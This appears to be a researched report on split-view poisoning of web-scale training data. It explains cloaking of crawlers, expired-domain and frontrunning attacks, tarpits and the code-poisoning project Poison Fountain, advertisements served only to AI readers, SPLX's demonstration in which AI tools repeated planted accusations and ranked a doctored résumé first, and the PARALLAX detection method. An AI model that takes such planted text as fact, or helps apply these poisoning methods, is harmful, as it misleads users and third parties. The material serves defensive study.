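# Split-view poisoning of web-scale training data: when crawlers and people are served different pages

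## How web pages become training data, and how two readers can get different pages

Developers train large AI models mostly on material from the web. A crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, copies billions of pages. Other programs extract text or pictures from the copies and discard whatever looks useless, and what remains is the training corpus. People read only a tiny fraction of it. Anyone who builds or audits such a corpus therefore assumes, usually without saying so, that the copy in the corpus matches the page a person would have seen at the same web address.

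Poisoning means planting material in training data to make the trained model misbehave. Some attackers want a future model to pass their claims or recommendations on to its users, as *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) points out. Others want to make the model worse, for instance by getting it to answer certain phrases with nonsense. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as one of these phrases.

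Split-view poisoning works because two readers of the same web address, whether people or programs, get different content. An auditor opens the address and finds an ordinary page, even though the model was trained on something else.

### From a web server to a training corpus

The address of a page on a small gardening site contains a domain name, which the gardener does not own outright. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) stresses that the Domain Name System, the directory that translates names into the network addresses of servers, grants short leases that the holder has to keep renewing. If the gardener stops paying, the lease lapses and the name becomes an expired domain, which someone else may register. Every old link to the page then leads to whatever the new holder puts there, even though the address has not changed.

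To fetch the page, a crawler sends the server a request containing the page's address and a user agent, the name that a browser or crawler declares for itself. Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes large archives of the web, runs its crawler under the name CCBot. A user agent can be false. Common Crawl warns that other crawlers call themselves CCBot, and it runs its own from dedicated network addresses. Some programs also identify themselves as browsers. The most popular tool for downloading image datasets, img2dataset, had the user agent of a 2020 version of Firefox written into its code, and Carlini and colleagues found that user agent on 77% of the traffic to domains they had bought for their study.

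The server responds with a status code (200 for success, 403 for a refusal, 404 for a missing page), some headers and the page itself. It can generate a new response for each request, using anything the request reveals about the sender.

Common Crawl then stores what it fetched in three kinds of file: WARC files with the raw response and a record of how the crawler asked for it, WAT files with metadata computed from the WARC, and WET files with the extracted plain text. The archive for August 2026 holds 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, fetched between 7 and 20 August (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). Compressed, its WARC files take up about 85 tebibytes and its WET files about 6. A builder who downloads only the WET files saves space but loses the original HTML and the record of the request, which an auditor would want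 later. Some stored copies also differ from the live page for ordinary technical reasons, since Common Crawl cuts off anything longer than 5 mebibytes. It also files responses with a status other than 200 separately, so a site that refused the crawler is missing from the main archive.

The curation pipeline then turns stored pages into a corpus. Graf and colleagues reconstructed the pipeline behind Dolma 3, an open corpus for training language models. An extraction tool pulls the main text out of the HTML and drops menus and boilerplate. Rule-based filters remove documents that come from blocklisted addresses, are too short or too long, or contain too many symbols or too much repetition. A language classifier keeps only documents to which it assigns a probability of English above 0.65. Another classifier scores writing quality, with a threshold that depends on the topic, and deduplication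 removes repeats. Except for the blocklists, these steps use the document's text, and none of them compares that text with what a person would find at the address.

Many models are trained on text from a few web archives. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in the corpora DCLM and FineWeb. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of tools that people use against AI crawlers, identifies the older corpus C4 as another that draws on Common Crawl. A misleading copy of a page that enters one Common Crawl archive could therefore end up in several training sets.

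### Crawls, index datasets and snapshot datasets

A dataset builder can run a crawler, download pages from a published list of addresses, or use copies someone else has stored. This choice determines who fetches each page, when, and under what name.

Running a crawler gives the builder the most control. The builder picks the user agent, the network and the date, and can keep every request and response. But the builder has no earlier copy from a trusted party to compare the pages against.

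An index dataset is a list of web addresses, each of which the user must download. LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images, is the standard example. The party that publishes the list is the maintainer, and the party that downloads the contents to train on them is the client. In the notation of Carlini and colleagues, the maintainer publishes $N$ pairs

$$(url_i, c_i), \quad i = 1, \dots, N,$$

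where $url_i$ is the address of an image and $c_i$ is the auxiliary data that goes with it, usually a caption or a label. The maintainer collected item $i$ at time $t_i$. The client fetches the same address at a later time $t_i' > t_i$. The caption comes from the index and stays as it was; the image comes from the live web. Maintainers work this way because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. The larger LAION-5B has five billion pairs, and its images would fill several hundred terabytes.

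The interval between collection ($t_i$) and download ($t_i'$) can be long even for a client who downloads on the day of release. COYO-700M, another image index, took nearly a year to collect, so its earliest entries were many months old when it came out. Carlini and colleagues use terms from the C programming language to describe an index as a set of constant pointers to values that can change, which users mistake for a set of pointers to constant values.

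A snapshot dataset consists of stored copies $x_i$ of pages, taken at times $t_i$. Every client gets the same files, no matter when it downloads them. Common Crawl's archives and Wikipedia's dumps are both snapshot datasets. Wikipedia publishes its dumps twice a month, and developers use them because Wikipedia forbids them to crawl the live site.

Sources use different terms for these datasets. Carlini and colleagues call index datasets "distributed" and snapshot datasets "centralized". IC3's *AI Data Security* (2025), the guidance that American security agencies and international partners issued in May 2025, uses "curated" for indexes such as LAION's, "collected" for Wikipedia, and "web-crawled" for the rest.

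### Three ways for the copy to differ

A server's response depends on the address requested, who requests it and when. The notation of Carlini and colleagues covers the address and the time but has no symbol for the visitor. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) write $C(u, \pi)$ for the response of page $u$ to a visitor $\pi$, where $\pi$ combines the visitor's declared name, the software that fetches the page and the network it connects from. Together, the two notations can distinguish three kinds of split.

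In a split by reader, a crawler and a person request the same page at nearly the same time and get different answers. Serving a crawler different content from what a person's browser gets is usually called cloaking. Chen and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites with two programs that differed only in the user agent. One identified itself as an ordinary browser and the other as ChatGPT-User, the name under which ChatGPT fetches pages for its users. The two got the same page on 74% of sites. The self-declared AI agent got an altered page on 5% and was refused on 21%. The refusal rate is probably lower for genuine agents, since a real vendor's fetcher, connecting from the vendor's published addresses, received 77% of the pages that the imitation had been refused. The altered pages matter more for poisoning, because the corpus builder can count refusals, but an altered page looks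 like any other.

In a split by date, the page changes between the maintainer's visit at $t_i$ and the client's visit at $t_i'$, perhaps because the domain has a new owner. The server may still show every visitor the same page on any given day.

Two readers can get different versions of a page by reading it at different times. If someone alters a page just before a snapshot and an editor soon corrects it, later visitors see the corrected text, but the snapshot permanently keeps the alteration. Deliberately exploiting this timing is called frontrunning poisoning. It suits sites that anyone can edit, where an outsider can change a page but can't stop editors from reverting the change.

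| Source of the data | Split by reader | Split by date | Split by moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own crawl | Open | Open if the crawl starts from an old list of addresses | Open in principle |
| Index dataset (LAION-400M) | Open, at collection and again at download | Open unless clients check hashes | Mostly closed, as clients download at different times |
| Snapshot of crawled pages (Common Crawl) | Open | Closed once published, open from one crawl to the next | Open in principle |
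| Snapshot of an editable site (Wikipedia dump) | Closed, as the site copies its own articles | Closed once published | Open |

The hashes in the table are cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of a file that change if any byte changes. A maintainer who has the original image $x_i$ can publish its hash $h_i = H(x_i)$ beside the address. The client computes $H(x_i')$ for the file it receives and discards the file if the result differs from $h_i$. This protects against the split by date, provided that the maintainer computed the hash before anyone tampered with the image.

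A matching hash shows that the client holds the same file as the maintainer. It doesn't show whether a person with a browser would have received that file, or whether the file was already poisoned when the maintainer stored it. Snapshots have the same limitation, because a client can confirm that an archive arrived intact even if it contains a page that the site prepared for crawlers. IC3 acknowledges this limitation for web-crawled datasets, which have no original curated view to hash. It advises organisations that cannot do the necessary checking to avoid such datasets until some trust infrastructure exists. Few developers of language models could follow that advice, given how much of the open corpora comes from Common Crawl.

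### The term and the question behind it

Carlini and colleagues introduced the term "split-view poisoning" in 2023 for a difference between what a dataset's maintainer saw and what people who download it later receive. The 2025 guidance that CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) presents as joint work with the National Security Agency, the FBI and partners abroad keeps that narrow meaning. From here on, the term also covers pages that differ depending on who requests them, because the weakness is the same. One address can return two different contents, and the person who vouches for the page has seen only one of them. Poisoning timed to the moment a page is captured is still called frontrunning.

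In 2023, Carlini and colleagues asked a question that earlier research had skipped: how can an attacker get poison into a dataset without guessing which parts of the web somebody will collect? Researchers had published hundreds of papers on what poisoned data does to a model, how to hide it and how to defend against it, but they had assumed that the attacker could already modify the training set. Some had found poisoning effective when it made up as little as 0.001% of the data, and later work has put the number of documents needed for a backdoor as low as 250. But a web corpus draws on billions of pages, and an attacker who scatters material around the web can't be sure that a crawler will ever collect it. Carlini and colleagues found that attackers can avoid this guesswork by using information about the datasets themselves, because an index lists the addresses that clients will fetch and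 regular snapshots are taken on a schedule.

The programme committee of the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper but objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is absent, and so exposes no fundamental flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked such protection. They compared this to SQL injection, an old way of attacking databases that still does damage because people do not always apply the known and complete defence. This seems a fair answer for the split by date. The objection hardly applies to the split by reader, because there is no standard protection that a builder could have neglected.

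### What the attacker can do

Carlini and colleagues assumed an attacker with little money, modest skill and no inside knowledge. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M would have cost about 60 US dollars, and Carlini called the attack trivial in a workshop talk, *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*. The attacker can change what a small number of addresses return, starting at some time $\hat{t}_i$ before the client or the snapshot program fetches them. The attacker knows which addresses are in the dataset, because the list is public, but cannot add or remove any or change the captions. Everyone else behaves honestly, so the maintainer gives all clients the same index and the download tool works as intended.

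Two more assumptions do most of the work. For index datasets, clients do not compare hashes. For snapshots, the people who look after the content need some time $\Delta$ to notice and undo a malicious change, so a change can slip into the copy if

$$t_i - \Delta \le \hat{t}_i \le t_i.$$

The threat model leaves out break-ins at websites and tampering with unencrypted traffic. Either would make the attack easier, so the model does not describe the worst case a builder could face.

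It fits the split by reader less well. In that split, the party that changes the content is normally the site's own operator, or a company that delivers pages for the operator, and neither has to buy a domain or time an edit so that it is collected before an editor can undo it. Chen and colleagues assume no malice, since a site may vary its pages for commercial or technical reasons, or to defend itself. Some operators do intend to harm models. *Anti-AI in the Wild* examines services that give crawlers poisoned text, and tarpits, which send them an endless maze of generated pages. The assumption that an attacker cannot add addresses also fails when a builder runs a crawler, because crawlers find new pages by following links that site owners write.

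Some poisoning of web data does not involve a split. Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who owns no pages and posts comments on other people's. Visitors and crawlers can see the same comment, so an auditor would not detect it by comparing the two views, although that comparison can expose a page that changes with its reader.

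## How sites recognise crawlers and what they serve them instead

A server must choose a response using only the request, the connection that carried it, and logs of earlier visits, so it can't be sure who sent the request. Many site owners leave the choice to a content delivery network (CDN), a company that relays traffic between sites and their visitors. Two CDNs, Cloudflare and Akamai, handle traffic for 49% of the sites that Chen and colleagues tested and account for 75% of the refusals. A single CDN rule can therefore change what a crawler collects from many domains.

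### Signals a server can act on

The user agent is the easiest signal to read, and the easiest to change because the crawler's operator types it in. Sites also rely on it heavily. Chen and colleagues looked at sites that refused a simple program when it used an AI crawler's user agent. On a university network, 61% of those refusals disappeared when the same program used Chrome's user agent instead.

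An operator can also change the crawler's network address by renting servers elsewhere. Many sites block addresses with a record of suspicious behaviour, but *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) found this insufficient by itself, since bots switch addresses easily. However, an operator cannot connect from an address that belongs to someone else. AI companies publish the address ranges their crawlers use, so a server can check any visitor that calls itself GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, against OpenAI's list and detect outsiders who have only copied the name.

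Sites can also recognise a program by how it sets up an encrypted connection. Before an encrypted page loads, the two machines negotiate how to encrypt it, using a protocol called TLS, and different programs open this negotiation in recognisably different ways, which gives each a kind of fingerprint. Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, found this signal by accident while testing what *Time* magazine's site sends to AI crawlers. When Lane sent requests under the name GPTBot from curl, a command-line download tool, the site refused them with status 406. A Python program using the same name got a page, and so did curl when it called itself Chrome. Changing the other headers and the version of the web protocol made no difference, so Lane concluded by elimination that the site's CDN was refusing visitors that declared themselves bots while connecting like a scripted tool. The first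 refusals were therefore due to the use of curl and were weak evidence of *Time*'s policy. A crawler's operator can change this fingerprint with some work, as Chen and colleagues did by writing a test program that imitates Chrome's.

Servers can also check whether a visitor runs scripts. Many pages arrive nearly empty, with JavaScript code that builds the visible text in the browser. The main AI vendors' crawlers do not run that code, according to Chen and colleagues, so a site can tell them from browsers even if they identify themselves as browsers. A crawler's operator can avoid this by using a full browser, but that takes much more computing per page. Copying Chrome's name and connection fingerprint without running scripts takes less computing, but about a tenth of the sites that accepted the real browser refused a program that did this.

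Behaviour over time is the hardest signal to disguise at scale. In a talk at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, a speaker described a fictitious company website that was built to attract bots and answered a billion requests in five months. One of the busiest crawlers, which the speaker attributed to Alibaba's Qwen, identified itself as Chrome and listed a Google search as its referrer, but its traffic spiked exactly on the hour, every hour, a pattern human readers would not produce. An operator can slow a crawler down and spread out its visits, but has limited room to do so when collecting billions of pages in a fortnight.

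### Signed requests

Because names are easy to fake and address lists are awkward to keep, the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is drafting a way for crawlers to prove who they are. In the group's September draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) write that dedicated address ranges are expensive and may come with a bad reputation from a previous user. They add that on a cloud platform, the address belongs to the platform, and little ties it to the company that rents the machine.

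Under the draft, a crawler's operator creates a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. The crawler signs each request with the private key and adds three headers: the signature, a description of what the signature covers, and the address of the public key. The server fetches the public key, checks the signature and keeps the key for later visits. The signature must cover at least the site being visited. It also has an expiry time, which Meunier and Major recommend setting no more than 24 hours ahead.

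A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the message. It does not prove that the operator is honest or that the site has agreed to the visit. Someone who sees a signed request may be able to replay it against the same site until it expires, unless the operator has tied the signature to a particular page.

This solves a problem for honest sites, since many refusals seem to be aimed at impostors. A university group or small company without its own address range could get the same benefit by using a signature.

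Signed requests let a dishonest site identify a crawler with the same certainty as an honest one. Suppose a site keeps a special page for one crawler and recognises it by user agent alone. An auditor who sends the crawler's user agent gets the special page. If the crawler signs its requests, the site can serve the special page only to signed requests, and an auditor without the private key sees only the public page. Sites can already do this with published address ranges, which is why Chen and colleagues call their figures for altered pages a lower bound. Signatures would extend the problem to crawlers that are now hard to identify.

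The draft does not require a site to send a signed crawler the page that a browser would get. Meunier and Major let the site decide how to treat signed and unsigned requests, and they list different levels of service for people and automated traffic among the reasons for identifying crawlers. Signing is also optional for the crawler, so a builder who signs to gain access can still fetch some pages unsigned, from an unrelated network, to check whether they differ.

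### Search engines had a witness

Sites showed crawlers special pages long before anyone trained a language model on the web. Spam sites gave a search engine's crawler a page designed to rank well and gave the people who clicked on the result a different one. Researchers had described the practice by 2005, and Chen and colleagues recount that the earliest detection systems compared a crawler's copy of a page with a browser's.

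The deception benefited a site only if people visited it, and visitors could see that the page did not match the search result and complain. Search engines could also punish the site. O'Reilly's *Content Delivery and Search Spider Control*, a chapter from a handbook on search optimisation, warns that serving different results by user agent may get a site removed from Google's index. It also reports that the head of Google's webspam team had threatened penalties for nearly all forms of cloaking.

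When a site serves an altered page to a training crawler, the people who later use the model don't see that page. They read answers that may draw on millions of pages, with no link back to the altered one. There is also no equivalent of removing the site from a search index unless the model's builder records where each document came from and is prepared to drop the site.

Google's staff still object to separate pages for machines. PPC Land reported that when John Mueller was asked about special versions of pages for language models, he replied, "Why would they want to see a page that no user sees?" He argued that models have learned from ordinary web pages from the start and have no trouble reading them.

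### What the crawler receives, and why

Chen and colleagues classify the ways a site can treat automated readers differently from human ones. The table uses their categories and adds how each would affect a training corpus.

| The crawler receives | Compared with the page a person sees | Common reasons | Effect on a corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal | An error, a time-out or a challenge page | Lack of consent, server load, a demand for payment | A gap, which the builder can count |
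| A shortened page | Part of the text | A lighter version for programs | Missing context |
| A different page | Other text, prices or items | A separate edition for bots, decoys, sabotage | Text that no human visitor has seen |
| Added text | The same page with more in it, sometimes hidden | Advertising, notes for AI readers, decoy links | Extra claims under the site's name |
| A pre-rendered page | The finished text, where a browser gets scripts that build it | Performance | Usually none |

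Serving crawlers a pre-rendered page is harmless, but it can mislead auditors. If an auditor compares that page with the raw file sent to a browser, before any scripts have run, the site appears to have added nearly all of the text for the crawler.

Sites usually withhold their work by refusing crawlers, and refusal is increasingly the default. Sites use robots.txt, a public file, to tell crawlers which pages they may fetch, but the file cannot stop crawlers from fetching the rest. In August, Rijo (2026) reported in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* that Cloudflare now writes this file from its customers' settings, and that domains funded by advertising disallow AI training unless the owner chooses otherwise. About 4% of the refusals in the survey by Chen and colleagues carried status 402, which sites use to ask the crawler to pay for the page.

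### Mazes and decoys

In March 2025 Cloudflare began offering its customers an alternative to blocking crawlers. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) explains that blocking a crawler alerts its operator, who can then try another disguise. The company instead generates pages in advance with a language model and adds hidden links to them on a customer's site. It serves these links only to visitors it suspects of unauthorised scraping, while people and verified crawlers get the ordinary page. A suspect that follows the links wastes time on irrelevant text and reveals that it is a bot, since no person would go four links deep into these pages. Cloudflare keeps the decoy text factual to avoid spreading misinformation, and uses scientific subjects unrelated to the site.

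Nepenthes, a tarpit that a pseudonymous programmer released in January 2025, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. According to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, site owners can use it defensively, to protect their own content, or "offensively", to waste crawlers' resources. In the programmer's description, quoted by OSnews, every page loads with a deliberate delay and contains dozens of links that lead only to more pages of the maze. The program generates pages at random but reproducibly, so a crawler that returns to a page finds the same content, as it would with an ordinary stored file. The owner can also fill the pages with babble from a simple statistical word generator, in the hope of hastening "model collapse", the decline of models trained on machine-made text.

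Iocaine is a later tarpit modelled on Nepenthes. With Nepenthes, the site owner links to the maze and waits for crawlers to enter it. According to iocaine's documentation, owners should instead put a reverse proxy, a server that receives every request first, in front of the whole site. The proxy sends AI crawlers to the generated garbage and everyone else to the real pages.

Iocaine produces a true split view, so an auditor could expose it by comparing the crawler's copy of a page with a browser's. A Nepenthes page can look the same to both, though people have no reason to visit it. Comparing copies would then miss it, and the auditor would have to notice instead that a small site had suddenly produced an implausible number of pages.

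### Sabotage

The tarpits mostly waste a crawler's time, whereas Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, is meant to harm the models. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes its website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The project gives site owners links to hide in their pages, and a crawler that follows one receives an endless supply of faulty material, mostly code with logic errors. An unnamed insider told *The Register* that the project's members work for major American AI companies.

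This material is harder to spot than babble. *Anti-AI in the Wild* examined samples of the code by hand and found invented facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic in 66.5% of them, and no such defect in the rest. A reviewer who opened a few files could easily see nothing wrong. Some output from these tools has already reached public web archives.

Deliberate poisoning is still a small part of the resistance to AI, at least on Reddit. *Anti-AI in the Wild* identified 3,312 posts there about anti-AI measures, of which 151 concerned data poisoning in this sense. Many more discussed altering images so that models learn badly from them, or detecting AI-written text.

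### Advertisements for machines

A respected publisher can serve machines a different page for money. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* reported in July 2026 that *Time* magazine was converting its pages to Markdown, a plain-text format, for AI readers and selling advertisements inside them. Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute were among the first buyers. Mobian, an advertising company, builds the pages and writes the advertisements as questions and answers about the brand. Its chief executive, Jonah Goodhart, told Digiday that influencing ChatGPT could influence everyone who uses it.

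Two developers then worked out how the site decides which version to serve. Schmalbach (2026), in *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, requested one health article repeatedly from the same machine and changed only the user agent. Requests identifying as Chrome or Google's search crawler returned 303,235 bytes of ordinary HTML, while those identifying as ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, returned 13,409 bytes of Markdown. The Markdown version of that article had no advertisement, but the Markdown version of a collection page contained a long block about Ally Bank that was missing from the page served to people.

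Lane found advertisements on about a quarter of the pages tested. On those pages, they came before the journalism and made up between 41% and 70% of the bytes. The two accounts disagree about GPTBot, which Schmalbach reported that the site refuses. Lane's first test gave the same result, but switching from curl to Python showed that the test tool had caused the refusal, so Lane's later finding is more reliable. Both developers were imitating the crawlers, so their tests cannot settle what the site sends to the real ones, which connect from published IP addresses. This limit also applies to Lane's finding that the site refuses Common Crawl.

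The practice was still going on in October, when Chen and colleagues sampled three of the publisher's pages. They found a bank's sponsored text on all three when they requested them under every AI crawler name they tried.

*Time* does label each advertisement as sponsored, but Lane objects that the label comes at the start of a long block. When a program cuts the page into passages, one from the middle loses the label and looks like the magazine's own reporting. Lane is discussing systems that look up pages to answer questions, but a training pipeline that splits or trims documents could lose the label in the same way.

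### Answers fetched live and models trained later

Most demonstrations of cloaking against AI concern live answers, where a program fetches a page after a user asks a question. For *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), the security company SPLX made a website for an invented designer. People saw an ordinary portfolio, while visitors with an AI product's user agent got a page that accused the designer of sabotage and misconduct. OpenAI's Atlas browser and other AI tools repeated the accusations.

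In a second test, SPLX put five invented résumés online and asked Atlas to rank the candidates. One candidate's page gave AI visitors an inflated version, and she came first with 88 out of 100. When SPLX instead supplied the résumés as human visitors saw them, in local files, she came last with 26. The switch to local files could also have affected the scores, but the other four candidates scored exactly the same both times, so the altered résumé is the likely cause. The demonstration was small, and SPLX sells protection against such attacks.

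Following the link in a live answer may not help a user who doubts the answer, as an SPLX engineer pointed out in CyberScoop's *OpenAI’s Atlas browser — and others — can be tricked by manipulated web content*. The link opens the normal page, and the user concludes that the model made the accusation up.

SPLX's scores don't measure how much a planted page would change a model that trained on it. In a live answer, the altered page may be one of only a few documents in the model's context, and its influence can end as soon as the site restores the page. In training, the same text is one document among billions, and a filter may remove it first. Any effect it does have appears months later and remains after the altered page is gone.

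Site owners can also treat training crawlers and live fetchers differently. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, distinguishes four uses: training, web search indexing, answers built from a search index, and pages fetched at a user's request. Robots.txt works for training and search crawlers, but most user-triggered fetchers ignore it. OpenAI uses different names for its training crawler, search crawler and live fetcher, so a site could serve each one a different page. An auditor therefore learns little about what GPTBot, the training crawler, stored by checking whether ChatGPT reports a page correctly.

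*Time*'s advertisements could affect both live AI answers and training data. Mobian measures their success by asking AI search engines the advertisers' questions, which tests live answers. But Lane received the same sponsored pages when making requests under the names of training crawlers, though nobody has yet shown that a model learned anything from them.

### The dispute over decoys

Site owners first object that AI companies took their work without consent, and that some of the resulting products compete with them. Owners also pay for the traffic crawlers create. In Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*, one interviewee said that the saving from fewer bot visits can almost cover the cost of the blocking service. Many owners can use only the controls their hosting company provides, a limit that Liu et al. (2025) investigated on more than 1,100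 professional artists' websites.

These are good arguments for refusal. The case for decoys also depends on refusal not working, and there is some evidence that it doesn't. According to *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, the crawlers of major AI companies generally obey robots.txt, but several applications built on language models do not consistently do so. A blocked crawler can also return under another name. Owners who set decoys can reply to critics that an operator who ignored a clear refusal cannot fairly demand accurate text.

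If false text does change a model, it usually harms people who had no part in the crawl, such as a programmer who trusts a faulty function, rather than the crawler's operator. The site owner also cannot choose which model learns from the decoy, and that model's developer may have used a public archive without ever visiting the site. Cloudflare avoids most of this harm by serving true but irrelevant text. Babble is probably less dangerous than plausible errors, since a reader can recognise it. The objection is strongest against Poison Fountain, whose output looks like normal code.

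Poison Fountain's supporters would not be persuaded, because they object to AI itself. They regard it as a threat to humanity that regulation can no longer stop, and the insider whom Landymore quotes called the project a weapon. Anyone who shares that view may accept some harm to users. For owners who only want to protect their work, serving false text is hard to justify when refusing the crawler or sending it into a harmless maze would do. The owners' best reply is that a harmless maze costs a large company too little to change its behaviour, but that reply would need evidence that poisoned pages make companies crawl less.

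Decoys can also reach people. A commenter on Schneier's *AI Data Poisoning* (2025) worried that Cloudflare would mistake people for bots, particularly those who use a virtual private network to hide their address. Schneier, a security expert, expected crawlers to become stealthier and decoys more convincing in response, with both sides wasting a good deal of energy. A corpus builder whose crawler hides its identity to avoid refusals is more likely to be served decoys, because Cloudflare aims its maze at crawlers that ignore a site's instructions and spares those it can verify.

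## Testing whether a crawler received the public page

A builder can look for cloaking by requesting a page twice, once under the crawler's name and once as an ordinary browser, and comparing the copies. But the copies often differ even when the site treats both visitors alike.

### Why two copies are not enough

A byte-by-byte comparison would report many ordinary pages as cloaked, because sites print the time on their pages, rotate advertisements and headlines, and test different layouts on different visitors. *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* (Wu and Davison, 2006) gives the example of a college homepage that features a different member of staff each time it loads, and cites research in which about 20% of web pages changed on every visit.

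Comparing only the main text is of limited help. When Chen and colleagues counted any difference in the text as cloaking, they flagged between 7.7% and 8.9% of sites for the various AI crawlers and fetchers. But they also flagged 7.2% of sites when both requests used Chrome's name, so most of the differences this test found were ordinary changes.

Since sites can also react to a visitor's network or software, the builder can't tell what caused a difference unless the test varies one signal at a time.

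### How PARALLAX allows for ordinary change

PARALLAX, the system that Chen and colleagues published in November 2026, measures how much a page changes on its own during the test. It sends 18 requests for each page over one to two minutes. The first and last use Chrome's user agent. In between, it sends requests with 15 other user agents in random order and inserts one more Chrome request at a random point as a control. All 18 requests come from the same program and network and imitate Chrome's connection fingerprint, so a crawler request differs from a Chrome request only in its user agent.

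If any of the three Chrome requests fails, PARALLAX discards the whole series. If all three succeed but a crawler gets an error, a challenge page or no answer within 25 seconds, the system records a refusal.

When the crawler does get a page, PARALLAX extracts the main text and cuts it into overlapping sequences of five words, known as 5-grams. The distance between two copies depends on how many sequences they share. If $X$ and $Y$ are the sets of sequences in the two copies, then

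$$\delta(X, Y) = 1 - \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|X \cup Y|}.$$

Identical texts have a distance of 0, and texts with no sequence in common have a distance of 1. Let $b_1$ be the opening Chrome copy, $b_2$ the closing one and $C$ the crawler's copy. The displacement of the crawler's copy is

$$\Delta = \min\{\delta(b_1, C),\ \delta(b_2, C)\} - \delta(b_1, b_2).$$

Taking the smaller distance accounts for a page that changed once during the test, because the crawler's copy should then match either the old version or the new one. Subtracting the distance between the Chrome copies accounts for a page that changes on every load.

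In a hypothetical example, each copy of a news page sent to Chrome contains 1,000 sequences, and the copy sent to GPTBot contains 700.

| Copies compared (invented numbers) | Sequences in both | Sequences in either | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening Chrome and closing Chrome | 950 | 1,050 | 0.095 |
| GPTBot and opening Chrome | 670 | 1,030 | 0.350 |
| GPTBot and closing Chrome | 690 | 1,010 | 0.317 |

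The displacement is 0.317 − 0.095 = 0.222. This is above the 0.05 threshold used in the main October test, so PARALLAX would flag this page as altered.

Displacement can miss a short insertion in a long page. In another invented example, a site adds a 60-word advertisement to the crawler's copy of a 3,000-word article and changes nothing else, so the distance is only about 0.02. PARALLAX therefore also counts the words in sentences that appear in the crawler's copy but in neither the opening nor the closing Chrome copy, then subtracts the number of words that normally appear or disappear between the two Chrome copies. Chen and colleagues call the result the excess, which is 60 in this example. The count includes text that people don't see on the page, such as HTML comments.

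There is no reason for a site to treat the control request differently from the other Chrome requests, so any flag on the control copy is a false alarm. Chen and colleagues set the thresholds so that the control would raise a false alarm on at most 1% of sites, with separate thresholds for stable and changeable pages. They fitted them on half of the sites and applied them to the other half, where the false alarm rate was 0.9%. The excess threshold was between 8 and 16 words. The same 1% limit applies to any crawler that a site treats like Chrome.

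A test with few false alarms could still miss most cloaking, so Chen and colleagues built 1,480 test pages from 40 articles and served altered versions of nearly all of them to AI crawlers only. PARALLAX detected 97% of the alterations. When they compared the crawler's copy with only one Chrome copy, they had to raise the thresholds to limit false alarms, and detection fell to 77%.

The 97% figure mostly reflects added text, since 30 of the 36 kinds of alteration inserted something. When the alteration removed a tenth of the article, PARALLAX detected it only 42% of the time. The test is therefore less reliable for finding missing caveats or corrections than for finding planted paragraphs.

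### What the training crawlers received

Chen and colleagues ran the test in October 2026 on the 10,000 most popular domains. Many of these serve no ordinary web page, and others belong to the same site as another domain on the list, which left 4,705 sites with usable results. The researchers tested each site's homepage and up to two other pages, and counted a site as refusing or altering pages if it did so for any of them.

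| Name in the request | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 27.8% | 4.1% |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | 25.3% | 3.9% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Chrome (the control) | 0.2% | 0.9% |

More than four times as many sites refused requests under a training crawler's name as under the unknown bot's. The difference in altered text was much smaller, between 1.0 and 1.4 percentage points. Most sites that alter their text for a training crawler probably do so for any program that doesn't identify itself as a browser, often by sending a simpler version of the page. Altered text was most common among the top 1,000 sites, where large platforms keep separate versions for bots.

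When Chen and colleagues fetched the flagged pages again four or five days later, 98.6% of the refusals to serve AI crawlers and fetchers recurred, as did 90% of the alterations, but only 5 of the 41 false alarms on the control recurred.

Less popular sites single out training crawlers more clearly. In a sample of domains ranked between 10,000 and one million, 2,047 sites gave usable results. Of these, 19.7% to 22.1% refused the three training crawlers, 7.8% to 10.9% refused the programs that fetch pages at a user's request, and 3.5% refused the unknown bot. Cloudflare handles traffic for half of these sites, and Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to a default Cloudflare rule against AI training.

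Only four of the popular sites sent AI crawlers text that addressed AI systems and was missing from the browser's copy. Two had instructions for coding agents in their documentation, one opened its documentation with a note for AI readers, and the fourth was the news publisher with sponsored pages for machines. Far more sites address AI systems openly. Chen and colleagues found 77 sites whose pages matched their list of typical phrases for steering a model, and 76 of these sent the same text to browsers. An auditor would find those phrases by searching the corpus, without comparing copies.

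The count of four covers only text that mentions or addresses AI, or that sponsors paid for, so it doesn't measure how many sites send crawlers false information. A language model sorted the added passages, and the researchers read those it marked as written for AI, sponsored or instructive, plus any that used related words. A faulty function or an invented date would contain no such clue. PARALLAX could still have flagged the page as altered, but the researchers might not have checked why.

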